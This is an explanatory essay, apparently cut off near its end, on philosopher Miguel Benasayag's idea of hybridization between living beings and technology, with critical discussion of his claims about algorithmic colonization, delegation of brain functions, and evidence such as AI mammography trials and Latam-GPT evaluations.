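# Miguel Benasayag on hybridization with technology as an alternative to rejection and submission

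## Who Benasayag is and the choice he refuses

Miguel Benasayag, born in Buenos Aires in 1953, is a philosopher, psychoanalyst and researcher in neurophysiology. He has lived in France since 1978 and writes about the effects of digital technology on living beings, especially people. He rejects both keeping the technology out, as many who share his worries want to do, and simply adapting to it, as many others think people should. He proposes hybridization instead, a process in which a living being and an artefact change together and form something new while remaining different from each other.

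### From prison to the laboratory

As a young man, Benasayag belonged to the PRT-ERP, an Argentine revolutionary party with its own guerrilla army. He was arrested in 1974, spent four years in prison, and then went into exile in France, according to *La IA está colonizando la vida y el cerebro*, an October 2026 interview in the Uruguayan weekly *Brecha*. His captors tortured him, as Liaudat (2024) notes in *We are witnessing a massive delegation of brain functions to machines*. He holds a medical degree from the University of Buenos Aires and a doctorate in psychology from Paris VII, and directs a laboratory on organisms and artefacts at the National University of Avellaneda in Argentina.

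In France, Benasayag founded the collective Malgré Tout ("in spite of everything") with a group of friends and artists. In *Lo vivo es aquello que no está totalmente sobredeterminado* (2025), he told Parera, Chelotti and Lera that when the collective began, people who still wanted political commitment were avoiding the complexity of the period, while researchers who took that complexity seriously had given up on commitment because they found it simplistic. The founders wanted to combine political commitment with serious attention to complexity.

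The science came largely through Francisco Varela, the Chilean biologist and philosopher who, with Humberto Maturana, had introduced the idea of autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of itself. Benasayag worked with Varela on the neurophysiology of perception at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. He learned from that research, among other things, that perception does not copy the world. The pain of a needle prick, for example, does not have the shape of a needle.

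He also came away disagreeing with the theories of emergence then in fashion, which explain order as the product of many simple interactions. He came to think they amounted to a new mechanistic picture of life. He faulted Varela's account of the living for leaving out heredity. In his view, this omission made room for the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who held that the border between the mental and the neural could be removed and that the neural works like a computer. Benasayag broke with this line of research and turned to what he calls the singularity of the living, his thesis that organisms differ from machines in kind, not degree. Although he can sound opposed to devices, he also worked for more than fifteen years on the cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives deaf people a sensation of sound.

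His main books on technology came out of that turn:

- *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* ("Augmented brain, diminished man") appeared in French in 2016, by the date in Textuel's *Miguel Benasayag*, a publisher's author page. The Spanish edition had come out a year earlier.
- *Fonctionner ou exister?* ("To function or to exist?") followed in 2018. Its Spanish edition, *¿Funcionamos o existimos?* (2021), has the subtitle "an answer to algorithmic colonization".
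- *La singularidad de lo vivo* ("The singularity of the living") sets out the thesis of that name. Benasayag dates the Buenos Aires edition to 2019.
- *La tyrannie des algorithmes* (2019) is a conversation with the anthropologist Régis Meyran, much of it about democracy. The translation, *The Tyranny of Algorithms* (2021), was his first book in English.
- *La inteligencia artificial no piensa (el cerebro tampoco)*, written with Ariel Pennisi, appeared in 2023. The title means "Artificial intelligence does not think (nor does the brain)". Thinking, on this account, is a collective and historical activity in which brains take part, so neither a brain nor a program does it alone.

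Gozalo Salellas (2023) reviewed the English edition of Benasayag's conversation with Meyran in *La condición antropológica del hombre algorítmico* and called it uneven, full of brilliant diagnoses but loose and apparently improvised. Similar caution applies to the interviews in which Benasayag has explained much of his position on AI, because he generalizes in them and his terms shift a little from one to the next.

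### Functioning and existing

Benasayag distinguishes functioning, which means working well or badly by some measure, from existing, which means living a life in which meaning is at stake. He told Liaudat that functioning spares people the question of meaning, because someone who goes through life thinking "I am functioning well" or "I am functioning badly" has a yardstick and can stop there. He thinks this is soothing, and he uses it to explain why people who know about ecological threats do not react to them.

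Benasayag's plainest example is a cake his daughters made for his mother's ninety-fourth birthday. They spent two hours on it and got everything dirty. Judged by functioning, buying a cake would clearly have been better, since it takes less time and leaves no mess. But it occurred to none of them to buy one, presumably because making the cake was part of the gift.

Benasayag told this story to Parera and colleagues in reply to a question about distance learning. Since GPS and video lectures both work, a person needs a reason to do without them. Benasayag said this reason cannot be discipline or morality, and he offered the cake as an example of the kind of reason a person could give. The example is less convincing when applied to GPS, because most drivers do not feel that they have lost something when a device finds the way, and it does not help persuade them that they have.

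Benasayag says that before the pandemic, 99% of psychologists of every school regarded remote consultation as heresy, and that now they have all adopted it. (He gives no source for the figure, and it reads as a manner of speaking.) He objects that the profession changed its practice without thinking about it, because the new way worked, and he calls such changes slides towards functioning. He does not argue that remote therapy is always worse.

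The same shift can change what a stage of life is for. In a 2020 review of *Fonctionner ou exister?*, Marsiglia highlights the book's pages on age. Industrial society equated old age with no longer producing, but Benasayag writes that old people today still belong as long as they consume. Young people, whose role is to take risks and waste energy, are expected to manage their lives by weighing costs and benefits.

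Benasayag distinguishes existing from functioning, but in the passage of the book that Marsiglia quotes, he declines to treat them as a dichotomy and asks for a lasting conflict between them. He sometimes talks as if humans exist, machines function, and people should function less. "The life of man is to exist, not to function as a machine," he said in Traces' *The machine of the world* (2024). In 2025 he said more bluntly that people function a great deal, and that the problem is that they exist only from time to time. He often catches himself giving a good answer that he has not thought about. His ideal life therefore still includes functioning, but he fears a life in which nothing opposes it.

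### What algorithmic colonization means

Benasayag uses the term "algorithmic colonization" for the spread of digital logic into life and culture in a way that denies that living things differ in kind from machines. A computer represents continuous reality as separate points, a procedure Benasayag called fantastic when speaking to Liaudat. In the 2025 article *El colonialismo algorítmico y la singularidad de lo vivo*, he argues that the trouble starts when researchers turn a procedure into a metaphysics. They then hold that everything is algorithmic, confuse the measurable with the objective, and treat their representation of reality as reality itself.

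Benasayag calls this colonial because he sees a parallel with an idea he takes from Bartolomé de las Casas, the sixteenth-century Spanish friar. In this idea, all people are human, but some have an incomplete humanity, which others must complete by kindness or by blows. Indigenous Americans and Africans then count as unfinished Europeans, and their alterity, their real otherness, is ignored. Colleagues who tell Benasayag that life and artefact share one nature and differ only in quantity are, he says, reciting the same dogma, with the living as an unfinished machine that has to catch up. Las Casas is better known for defending indigenous people against the conquerors, which if anything helps the comparison, because a well-meaning person can deny alterity too.

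Benasayag says that most researchers now see the difference between the living and the non-living as one of quantity. His evidence is remarks from colleagues and a few well-known books, including Changeux's *L'homme neuronal* and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. In *Nous ne sommes pas des machines* (2017), he told Ravet that Dawkins's book explains the whole by an almost arbitrarily chosen part. This is thin support for a claim about a whole profession, but the definition does not depend on how many researchers hold the view. He also finds signs of the same confusion outside the laboratory, where people say that they have a dialogue with ChatGPT. Nobody ever claimed to have one with a calculator or a spelling checker, and in his view the human is still the only subject in the exchange.

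### Why refusal fails

According to Marsiglia, *Fonctionner ou exister?* describes the tendency opposed to colonization, in which people fight for the purity of the human and reject every technique as dangerous in itself.

Benasayag denies that there is anything pure left to defend from technology. In the 2025 article, he writes that no plant, animal, ecosystem or human being today has escaped hybridization with the products of technology. He uses the term broadly, to cover transplanted genes, implanted chips and also pollution, because pollution has changed how living things function all over the planet. By this definition, even someone who has never touched a telephone is already a changed organism.

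The argument works against purity but is weak against abstention, since having pesticide in the blood is no reason to use a chatbot. "Hybridized" here also means little more than "altered", while Benasayag asks for much more when he recommends hybridization.

Benasayag therefore relies more on a second, simpler point, that digital technology is here to stay. In a 2021 interview, PAC-G asked him whether people should quit the digital world or fight for a different one. He answered that nobody can look at the future in a rear-view mirror. Accepting that the digital exists does not mean agreeing with it, he said, and the useful question is how to deal with it, not whether to be for or against it. In *Colonizzati e pensanti*, he told Madrussan with some bitterness that the digital, unlike a number of living species, will not disappear. He thinks trying to stop students from using generative AI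 is a lost cause and that teachers would do better to work on how students use it.

This forecast is about the technology as a whole, and it leaves room for particular refusals. Benasayag approves of at least one. The writer Raúl Zibechi told him about a small Guaraní village in Paraguay whose people had decided not to connect to the internet before ten at night, and Benasayag cited it to Liaudat as an example of prudence. The villagers still used the internet, and what Benasayag rejects is the hope of staying outside the digital world altogether.

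### Why submission fails

Some of Benasayag's colleagues came close to saying that they submit to machines, which few people would say. When he first published on how the brain changes after people hand tasks to digital devices, he expected an argument, but these colleagues agreed with him. They added that artificial networks connected to the brain would from now on do what the brain used to do.

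Benasayag aims his case against submission mainly at ordinary users, who regard the machine as a tool and themselves as in charge. He told Madrussan that nobody can use the digital world as an instrument in the service of thought, because it is already formatting thought. Calling the machine a tool assumes that people are separate from it, and he holds that they no longer are. He has more than once compared the change to moving house. He thinks the inhabitants have changed along with the rooms, whereas the usual view is that the same people have to learn their way around a new house.

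He explained how this happens in *Crediamo di programmare l'AI, ma sono le macchine a cambiarci*, a June 2026 interview in Giornale di Brescia. Human beings, he said, are never wholly consistent. They have irrational desires and do not coincide even with themselves. A machine has no desires or body, is entirely coherent, and makes only technical errors. People who spend more and more time with machines, often with some affection, gradually lose their own complexity and become a little "machinic". They do not notice, because the change is not outwardly visible.

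Benasayag calls the machine transparent and free of all ambiguity, which describes a calculator better than a chatbot. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, for reasons its makers often cannot trace. His argument can still hold if it means that no desire or inner conflict lies behind the answers.

The evidence is a bigger difficulty. Benasayag told the newspaper that research shows people being formatted by machines, but he named no study. The study he described to Liaudat as the most paradigmatic is about taxi drivers who leave navigation to GPS. A change in how drivers map a city would be a real finding, but a much narrower one than a change in how people relate to themselves and others.

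Benasayag's argument also creates a problem for his own position. If the machine has already formatted everyone's thought, it is not obvious who could still think of something better. He recognizes this, and told Madrussan that the difficulty is to invent an alternative use of the digital while being colonized by it.

### Neither technophobe nor technophile

Benasayag has for years refused both to reject technology and to submit to it. In 2017, after a computer had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, he told Ravet that the result was neither alarming nor impressive. He compared the computer to a lift, which can raise more weight than he can but has no wish to go up. He argued that humans and machines cannot be compared, and that comparing them drives some people to technophobia and others to total technophilia, both of which he considered harmful. Leduc (2020), reviewing *La tyrannie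 des algorithmes*, likewise found that the book does not seek to condemn technology. In 2024 Benasayag told Liaudat that criticizing technophilia does not make a person technophobic.

The spread of generative AI has not moved him to either side. In October 2025 he told Parera and colleagues that there is no going back, which leaves either algorithmic colonization, with a suicidal kind of functioning, or what he calls a virtuous hybridization. He described himself as a militant of hybridization. In June 2026 he repeated to the Giornale di Brescia that the question is not whether to be technophobic or technophilic, and that nobody is being asked to pick a camp.

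His interviews of October 2026 have a darker tone. The one in Brecha is headlined with the claim that AI is colonizing life and the brain, and its introduction reports his concern that the brain is increasingly separate from the body. In *Asimilarse al tiempo de la máquina es aplastar el tiempo biológico* (Gareca, 2026), an interview in the Argentine daily La Nación, he said that assimilating oneself to the time of the machine crushes biological and cultural time. But there too he was discussing the terms of people's relation with technology, and he said the important thing is that the linearity of calculation should not cancel out life.

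## What hybridization means and how it differs from colonization

Benasayag told Liaudat that hybridization happens when two different entities produce a third, in which they mix in a certain sense. He regards it as a normal part of evolution, because new tools, such as a violin, change the people who use them.

### How two things make a third

A violin and a person who cannot play it exist independently of each other. Practice changes connections in the person's brain until, Benasayag says, the player is no longer the same person. During a performance, the human, the violin and the score are integrated, and the result is playing that neither the violin nor the untrained person could have produced. He adds that the player has evolved along with the instrument rather than swallowed it. The violin remains a physical object that the player can put away.

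The violin example illustrates the other half of the definition less well, because Benasayag describes no change in the violin. A single violin changes little in one musician's hands, so mutual change is easier to see over generations. Nineteenth-century players adapted the violin to their bodies by adding the chin rest, which freed the left hand from holding the instrument up.

Benasayag thinks digital technology has changed people far more than violins have. Following the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, he classifies living things by what their bodies can do, and for about thirty years human bodies have been able to communicate instantly at any distance. If ants or horses acquired this ability, he says, people would be amazed. He calls the human case a macromutation. The ability is not inherited genetically, so this is not a mutation in the biological sense, but the word conveys how large he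 thinks the change is.

The cochlear implant is a more intimate case than the violin, because surgeons place it at the endings of the auditory nerve. Benasayag, who studied it with Varela, told the French medical journal Pratiques (2017) that one can speak of "intrusive hybridization" in this case, but he gave no findings about patients. He distinguished medicine that repairs, as glasses and pacemakers do, from medicine that claims to augment healthy people, and he objected to presenting the second as more of the first. In his view, hybridization does not require surgery. He counts a driver who relies on GPS as part of a network in which pieces of brain and pieces of machine already work together.

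### The two senses of hybridization

When Liaudat reminded Benasayag in an interview that he had called the hybridization of organism and artefact "an irreversible fact", Benasayag defended the phrase. Later in the interview, he said that what is happening now is not hybridization but a crushing of the living. The two statements are compatible only because he uses "hybridization" in two senses.

The first sense of hybridization is descriptive and covers any living thing if technology has altered how it functions, even through pollution. "We are already cyborgs," Benasayag told Puiggrós and Cannelotto (2025), in *Ya somos cyborgs*. Puiggrós had been watching through the window as a young woman swept while talking on her phone. Benasayag said the woman was a cyborg without knowing it, and that nobody needs to grow antennae to become one. Hybridization in this sense is irreversible, and he is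 not praising it.

The second sense is normative. Benasayag spoke of a "true hybridization" in 2017 and a "virtuous" one in 2025. In *El cerebro no piensa, piensa el cuerpo*, a set of excerpts from their book on AI, Benasayag and Pennisi (2024) look for "decolonized" forms. Everyone is already hybridized in the descriptive sense, but people have to achieve hybridization in the normative sense, and he thinks they mostly have not. He does not always keep the two senses distinct. In the *Pratiques* interview, he denies that the present mixing is a true hybridization, then uses the word without a qualifier for some researchers' hope of reproducing love in a digital circuit so that they can modify or prevent it.

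True hybridization, unlike colonization, depends on recognizing that living things and artefacts differ in kind. People who recognize this can ask how to combine the two and how to regulate the combination, which are questions that don't arise for anyone who thinks organisms and devices are the same sort of thing.

Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that people need a practical knowledge of the difference between living things and machines. Requiring them to hold a belief about it seems wrong, because a violinist needs no theory of life, and a philosopher who is sure of the difference can still spend every evening on a phone. For Benasayag and Pennisi, practical knowledge means letting a person's situation, rather than the machine, determine which possibilities to pursue. In an example Benasayag gave Madrussan, a teenager in love with the girl next door will certainly ask ChatGPT what to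 do, and should then treat the answer as raw material to work on for himself. Benasayag says the same to artists and journalists, adding that a mediocre journalist just prints what the chatbot returns.

Benasayag also describes the danger more quantitatively. He and Pennisi picture thinking as the result of many forces, or vectors, including brains, culture and now machines. The result is never identical to any one force, but a very strong force can steer it, and Benasayag believes the machine's share is growing. Colonization is then a matter of degree, even if the difference between the living and the machine is absolute. A reader who doubts his metaphysics can still ask how much of a result comes from the person.

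### Organisms, aggregates and mixed things

When Pope Francis invited Benasayag to the Vatican to discuss artificial and biological life, Benasayag told him that the difference between them could not be the soul. By Benasayag's account, Francis replied, "That's why we called you." Benasayag instead bases the difference on organicity, the way a living thing holds together as a whole.

Benasayag takes the idea from Kant's third *Critique*. He told Traces that each part of an organism works according to both its own nature and that of the whole, and that nobody can conceive of the part on its own. An aggregate is only a sum of functions. He told Madrussan that in a living thing, the whole comes before the organs. For instance, a fertilized egg is one living thing before it has a heart, whereas a factory has to make a phone's parts before there is a phone.

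Being a whole also means having limits. In his 2025 article, Benasayag writes that a machine is potentially infinite because someone can always add another module, whereas additions beyond a certain point diminish a living being. His account of memory in Pratiques shows how this could happen. More storage improves a hard disk, but a healthy human memory selects, alters and forgets. He thinks that a person who could do none of these, and so recalled everything perfectly, would be in a sort of psychosis.

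Benasayag relies here on Kant's distinction between limits and borders, as Mazzeo (2021) explains in *Miguel Benasayag, La singolarità del vivente*, a review of the Italian edition of *La singularidad de lo vivo*. People can cross borders, but their limits are part of what they are. Benasayag holds that meaning depends on such limits, because only a bounded living unit can have something at stake. He denies that a machine is a unit. He told *Pratiques* that a lift cannot exist as a lift without a motor, and that the lift and motor need a building.

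But organisms depend on other things too. Benasayag points out that feeling and perception depend partly on gut bacteria, and he told Ravet that nobody can isolate the body from the world. If a lift lacks unity because it needs a building, then human beings should lack unity too, because they need bacteria.

A better criterion appears in Mazzeo's summary of the book. An organism stays alive by losing and renewing its material parts, and a newborn soon loses almost all the cells and molecules it had at birth. A stone or a computer lasts only as long as it keeps its parts. Technicians can replace every component of a computer, but it does not renew itself. Mazzeo also reports the claim that feedback occurs in artefacts but not in the biological field. That claim is hard to accept, since bodies use feedback to keep their temperature and blood sugar steady, but the argument from renewal does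 not depend on it.

Benasayag places what he calls mixed things, such as language, the economy, cities and technique, between organisms and aggregates. They take in and shed elements as organisms do, but they are not autonomous and work only if living beings "capture" them. A language without speakers, for example, gains no new words. He classes computers and smartphones as aggregates but technique as mixed, presumably because a phone is an object and technique is a way of living with objects.

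Mixed things have no consciousness or intentions, so technique has no aims of its own that would make it an enemy. This leaves room for Benasayag's alternative to rejection and submission. Technique can serve the living if they capture it, or colonize them if they do not. Mazzeo's examples of colonization are algorithms that answer people's emails and robots used as sexual partners.

### The colonial analogy

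Benasayag thinks that denying the difference between a biological brain and a digital model of one is harmful as well as biologically mistaken. He compares it to the colonial view of native peoples as incompletely human. People who see others as unfinished versions of themselves treat every difference as a fault. He said in *Pratiques* that his opponents do see a difference between the two brains, but think it consists of the biological brain's defects.

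The analogy supports less than Benasayag concludes from it. Colonizers did not always say that natives were the same in kind as themselves. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who debated Las Casas at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, defended conquest by arguing that indigenous Americans were slaves by nature. Sepúlveda and gentler colonizers both ranked peoples on a single scale with Europeans at the top. A biologist can reject such a ranking of organisms and machines and still believe that they differ only in complexity.

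Bonfiglioli and Pavani (2020) argue that deaf people who oppose the cochlear implant may be protecting values much like those that the general public invokes against enhancing healthy minds. Pietropaolo, in *Corpo estraneo, identità sorda e intrusione medica*, declines to treat deafness as a deficit and examines how the implant reshapes deaf people's subjectivity. On this view, anyone who calls the implant a repair is treating a deaf person as an unfinished hearing person, which is the pattern Benasayag condemns.

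Benasayag's distinction between repair and augmentation cannot settle the dispute over hearing implants, because the two sides disagree about whether deafness needs repair. His condition for hybridization might work better if he also applied it to differences among people. An implant could then count as hybridization when someone adds hearing to their life as a deaf person, and as colonization when a clinic treats deafness as an error to correct.

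### What AI's new creations change

Benasayag told Madrussan that generative AI systems refute the belief that only humans create, because they can produce something totally new. But he holds that what they produce has meaning only for living beings. With Pennisi, he gives the example of a poem about a sunset. A machine can assemble one in any style, but it is a poem only for a living being, to whom a sunset can appear beautiful. He told Madrussan that adding a module for self-awareness would not help, since it would be just one more app. In his view, the great difference between machines and living beings is the body, with its sensations and drives.

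Even an impressive AI result therefore does not weaken his main argument. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians have long failed to prove, Benasayag can accept that the proof is new and correct and still say that it means something only to the people who read it.

Such a proof is harder to reconcile with what he and Pennisi say about ability. They compare ChatGPT to a writer who strings together commonplaces, but the answer to a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades is not a commonplace. They also say that ChatGPT can never be at a "border", a moment when a culture changes and its old forms stop making sense, because it always looks for the good configuration. Their example is that figurative painting stopped in 1900, though it actually continued. A proof does not refute this second claim. Mathematicians have already posed the question and agreed on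 what would count as an answer, so the system does not have to notice that a whole way of working no longer makes sense.

If no machine achievement counts as evidence against a qualitative difference between organisms and machines, machine failures can't count as evidence for it. Benasayag seems to recognize this when he writes that people who look for a quality the machine still lacks have already taken the position of the defeated. His case therefore has to rest on his account of organisms. He admitted to Traces that a qualitative difference is very difficult to affirm scientifically, because researchers reason only about what they can measure.

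### Chatonsky's case against fusion

The artist Grégory Chatonsky argues for keeping human and machine distinct without relying on biology. In *L'anthropotechnologie comme disparation*, he attacks the popular image of human and machine merging into one augmented being. He prefers "disparation", the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for a tension between two realities that are not already compatible. Simondon's example is eyesight, in which each eye receives a slightly different image and the nervous system holds the two together without merging them, producing depth. There would be no depth if the images were identical or too different to combine. Chatonsky explicitly says that the product of disparation is not a hybridization.

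Chatonsky does not mention Benasayag, and his objection applies more to some of Benasayag's wording than to his position. Saying that two entities "mix" suggests fusion, but Benasayag's normative sense of hybridization already requires the two to stay different. Both fear what would happen if that difference disappeared, and Chatonsky writes that total fusion would leave nobody a position from which to criticize.

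Chatonsky and Benasayag disagree about how machines differ from living beings. Chatonsky needs only a productive gap between them, which can shrink. He found the early language model GPT-2 more fruitful to write with than later models because engineers had not yet tuned it so closely to what people expect. For Benasayag, a machine remains different in kind however well it imitates a person. Chatonsky's view is easier to defend because it would hold even if life and machines turned out to form a continuum. But a gap alone gives no reason to protect living beings over machines, which Benasayag wants to do.

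### The wager on caution

In his 2025 article, Benasayag offers a wager to those who doubt the singularity of the living. If the living is different in kind, people who ignore the difference endanger a whole mode of existence. If it is not, he writes, there are no harmful consequences, and he and his colleagues will only have wasted their time by being too prudent.

That may be true of researchers, but in hospitals the harm can go beyond lost time. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the results of a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference was not statistically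 significant. Whether or not living things are singular, a health service that held the tool back out of caution would miss about seven more of every hundred cancers at screening.

The best reply on Benasayag's behalf comes from a Paris talk reported by UP' Magazine (2015), in which he said that limits on innovation should be "red lights" and not "walls", giving people time to observe what a new technique does to bodies. A randomized trial is a good example of a red light. The Swedish researchers compared screening with and without the tool and measured what happened to the women. Radiologists remained involved, and nobody had to believe that a patient is a collection of modules. Benasayag dislikes medicine that replaces patients with statistical profiles, but he could accept this use of AI as hybridization.

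Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 ecancer report. Benasayag expects people to lose abilities they hand over to machines, so he could also ask whether radiologists who work with AI become worse at reading images without it, which the cancer figures do not measure.

This reply supports caution but is incompatible with the claim that caution does no harm. During the trial, women in the comparison group had the less sensitive screening, and a longer delay would have left more women with it. Benasayag would have to say, for each technique, how long people should wait and what possible harm justifies the delay.

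## How a technique becomes adapted to places and bodies

Benasayag thinks that humans took thousands of years to absorb writing and have had only a few decades to absorb digital technology. In his account, absorption begins when people hand a tool some task that the brain or body used to do, which he calls the delegation of functions. They then learn more at second hand and less from direct experience. Over time the brain finds new uses for the capacity that delegation has freed, which he calls recycling, and people in different places make the technique their own in different ways. He calls this adaptation to particular places, bodies and ways of life territorialization. Deterritorialization, the loosening of those ties, begins with delegation.

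### Delegation and recycling

Benasayag told Parera and colleagues that species that evolve together normally delegate functions to each other, as dogs and humans did, and he does not regard delegation as a fault. For example, a shepherd who sleeps while a dog listens for wolves has delegated part of the listening.

Benasayag worries about what happens to the brain capacity people stop using when they delegate a task to technology. He compares the brain to a muscle, which wastes away without use. A physiotherapist can teach a patient to work the muscle through a different movement, and recycling similarly gives networks of neurons a different task. He told Liaudat that brain areas that used to pick out signs in nature took on reading and writing. Delegation without recycling leads to atrophy, which he says is reversible, but only if people act to reverse it.

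### Speech, writing and algorithms

Benasayag counts three great revolutions in how humans live and how their brains work. The earliest was articulate speech, which gave humans great power but replaced some bodily experience. A person who hears that there is a hole ahead does not have to fall into it to find out. He estimates that people delegated 40 or 50% of functions to speech, but he admits that no study exists, and it is unclear what the percentage would measure. Languages then multiplied because people in Asia needed to say different things from people in the Caribbean.

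Writing followed about 5,000 years ago. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory, and Benasayag finds it almost comical that neurophysiologists now give the same warning about digital devices. In his 2025 article, Benasayag says that writing also diversified into hundreds of scripts, each bound up with the place and sensory life of the people who used it.

Benasayag's history is sometimes imprecise. The oldest known Chinese writing is about two thousand years younger than the oldest Mesopotamian writing, but he told Parera and colleagues that the original writing systems all appeared within about a century of each other, without contact. He took this as a sign that the world is organic.

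Benasayag told Madrussan that the algorithmic revolution had lasted about thirty years, and told Parera and colleagues forty. Comparing those decades with the whole 5,000-year history of writing exaggerates the contrast, because they cover only the beginning of the digital period. A fairer comparison would be with writing's first forty years. Mesopotamian scribes used it mainly to keep accounts, and the oldest known literary texts are centuries younger, so an observer at the time could have concluded that writing was useful only for accounting. This supports Benasayag's view that adaptation is slow, but it also makes the lack of a digital equivalent of poetry after forty years weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

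### Poetry as transgressive use

Poetry and literature are Benasayag's best examples of hybridization with writing. In his reading, Socrates feared that writing would lose the breath of living speech. Plato wrote, but he conceded in his *Seventh Letter* that nobody can put philosophy wholly into writing. Poets start from the same limit and force writing to convey something that is not on the page.

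Benasayag calls this a transgressive use and explains it with the example of a love letter. Someone who writes only "I have no words" has given up at once, and the reader will want them to write a bit more. A good poet also fails to say everything, but only after reaching the limits of what language can say.

In the article, a transgressive use makes a technique express what it was not built to express. In the interview with Liaudat, a transgressive use of digital technology serves the living and no longer serves functioning. Poetry fits both descriptions, but other cases fit only one. A swindler who robs lonely people through a dating app uses it in a way its designers never intended, but nobody would say this serves life. A cochlear implant serves its user by doing what engineers built it to do. Benasayag therefore needs to judge a use by whether it serves the living, since using a technique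 against its design is at most a common way of doing so.

### Kusch and the water pump

Sometimes a people decides that it cannot absorb a technique. Benasayag takes this idea from Rodolfo Kusch, an Argentine philosopher and anthropologist who wrote *Indigenous and Popular Thinking in América* (1970). Kusch wrote of integrating or metabolizing a technique. A culture that metabolizes a tool takes it in while remaining the same culture, much as a body turns food into more of itself.

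Benasayag describes an indigenous community in Bolivia that refused a water pump during a drought. He says someone from Buenos Aires cannot understand this, because the pump would solve the problem. The community saw, "rightly or wrongly", that their way of being might not adapt to or survive such a powerful pump. He thinks ChatGPT now puts everyone in a similar position.

He does not name the community or say how it fared in the drought, so the story explains why the community refused but does not show that refusing was wise. A culture also does not survive if its members have to leave because their fields have dried up. And the people who carry the water may disagree with those who speak for the community.

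A more recent dispute leaves more room for positions between acceptance and refusal. AIthropology Lab's *Una lengua no es un evento* (2026) describes Indigenous voices in Mexico, including the writer Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, who defend a collective right to decide which technologies to use for their languages. That right would let a community decide whether its language should go into an AI model, and on what conditions. Setting conditions is closer to metabolizing than a flat refusal is, and it fits Benasayag's remark to Liaudat that a culture can absorb new techniques with some prudence but has to discuss them.

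### Why the digital case has stalled

Benasayag thinks that this absorption has barely begun for digital technology, partly because the technology spread so quickly and so widely. Whole peoples lived without writing long after others had invented it, so delegation to writing was never total. Algorithms, by contrast, entered administration, science and daily life almost everywhere within a generation. He told Madrussan that this left no time to metabolize them.

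He also blames uniformity, arguing in the 2025 article that computers divide the world into separate units in the same way whatever the country or language. He grants that programs differ and can produce French or Chinese. But while he sees different languages as different ways of speaking about the world, he does not think different programs are different ways of digitizing it.

Benasayag illustrates the effect with two boys who have the same interface on their phones, one in Zurich and the other in Jujuy, a province in the far north-west of Argentina. The interface shows the boy in Zurich a world fairly close to his own. Benasayag told Liaudat that nothing the boy in Jujuy experiences through it has to do with his world. The same technology therefore pulls the boy in Jujuy much further from his surroundings than the boy in Zurich.

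The example is persuasive, but it does not support the argument about discrete units. Both phones reduce everything to the same digits, so the digits cannot explain why the boy in Jujuy is worse off. The difference must lie in what companies put on the screen and whom they had in mind. Both boys also learn the Latin alphabet, which divides continuous speech into a couple of dozen letters. Sharing those letters with German does not make Spanish poetry less rooted. If people could territorialize a common alphabet through what they wrote with it, they may be able to do the same with a common digital code. Benasayag allows for this possibility. He writes that reterritorialization is not impossible, but that people do not yet know how to achieve it.

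There is some evidence that AI systems fit some places better than others, even within one language. Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about the cultures of 20 Latin American countries and a similar set about Spain. Every model they tested did better on Spain. Asked in Spanish, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 88.0% of the questions about Spain and 81.5% of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. Mistral-large correctly answered 87.6% and 85.4%. The gap is in the direction Benasayag would expect, though the questions about Spain may have been easier.

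### Latam-GPT as a test case

If uniformity is the obstacle, a language model that people in a region build from their own texts should be a step towards territorialization. Benasayag has not proposed this test, which is an inference from his account. Latam-GPT is a good candidate. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the project, and President Gabriel Boric presented the model in February 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*.

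The developers took Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on about 297 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the data came from 20 countries and covered topics ranging from food to mythology.

CENIA released Latam-GPT in June without any test results, so the researcher Vladimir Araujo tested it himself in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. The model gave acceptable answers to 39.5% of 104,847 questions about Latin American culture. Meta's own instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 scored 37.6%, and two newer but smaller models scored 31.3% and 27.1%. Araujo credits the regional data for Latam-GPT's lead. But Llama was already well ahead of the newer models without that data, and the data seems to have added only about two percentage points.

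Gemma 4, one of the newer models, beat Latam-GPT by 67.0% to 54.2% on a smaller set of 500 questions that people had reviewed. The regional training may also have weakened the model's general reasoning. Latam-GPT scored 45.8% on a general reasoning test in Spanish, against 61.5% for Meta's version. Araujo suspects that the model lost old abilities as it learned new material, but he cannot confirm this without an intermediate version that CENIA has not released.

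Latam-GPT also depends on companies outside the region. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* points out that developers who fine-tune an existing model inherit its cultural biases and its way of splitting text into tokens. CENIA went further than fine-tuning, but it too began with Meta's model. The system runs on Microsoft's cloud service, and TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft has promised $250,000 in credits for it. The model card lists support only for Spanish, Portuguese and English, so a family in Jujuy that speaks Quechua at home would gain little from it.

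When choosing between digital projects, it is more useful to ask who decides what goes into a model and what people can then do with it than to ask whether it relies on discrete units. Every digital model relies on them, including any that Quechua speakers might build from scratch. Latam-GPT therefore fails the discrete-units standard too, but it does better on the other two questions, because institutions in the region gathered the texts with permission, and others can download the model and adapt it.

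Knowledge tests cannot settle whether a model has adapted to a place. Karmim and colleagues, for example, ask on which day of the month people in Argentina and neighbouring countries traditionally eat gnocchi. A model can supply the answer, the 29th, to someone who has never had the dinner. Benasayag calls such an answer information and distinguishes it from comprehension, which a person acquires through a body in a particular place, for instance by eating gnocchi with the family every month.

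### What the brain studies show

Benasayag's claim that delegation is already changing brains rests mainly on a study of taxi drivers. He told Liaudat that he and his colleagues followed two groups of new drivers, one in Paris that used GPS and one in London that did not. After three years, he said, the subcortical nuclei that map time and space were poorly developed in the Paris drivers but not in the London drivers. A year later he told Parera and colleagues that these nuclei atrophy, and that the study had been repeated 120 times, always with the same result.

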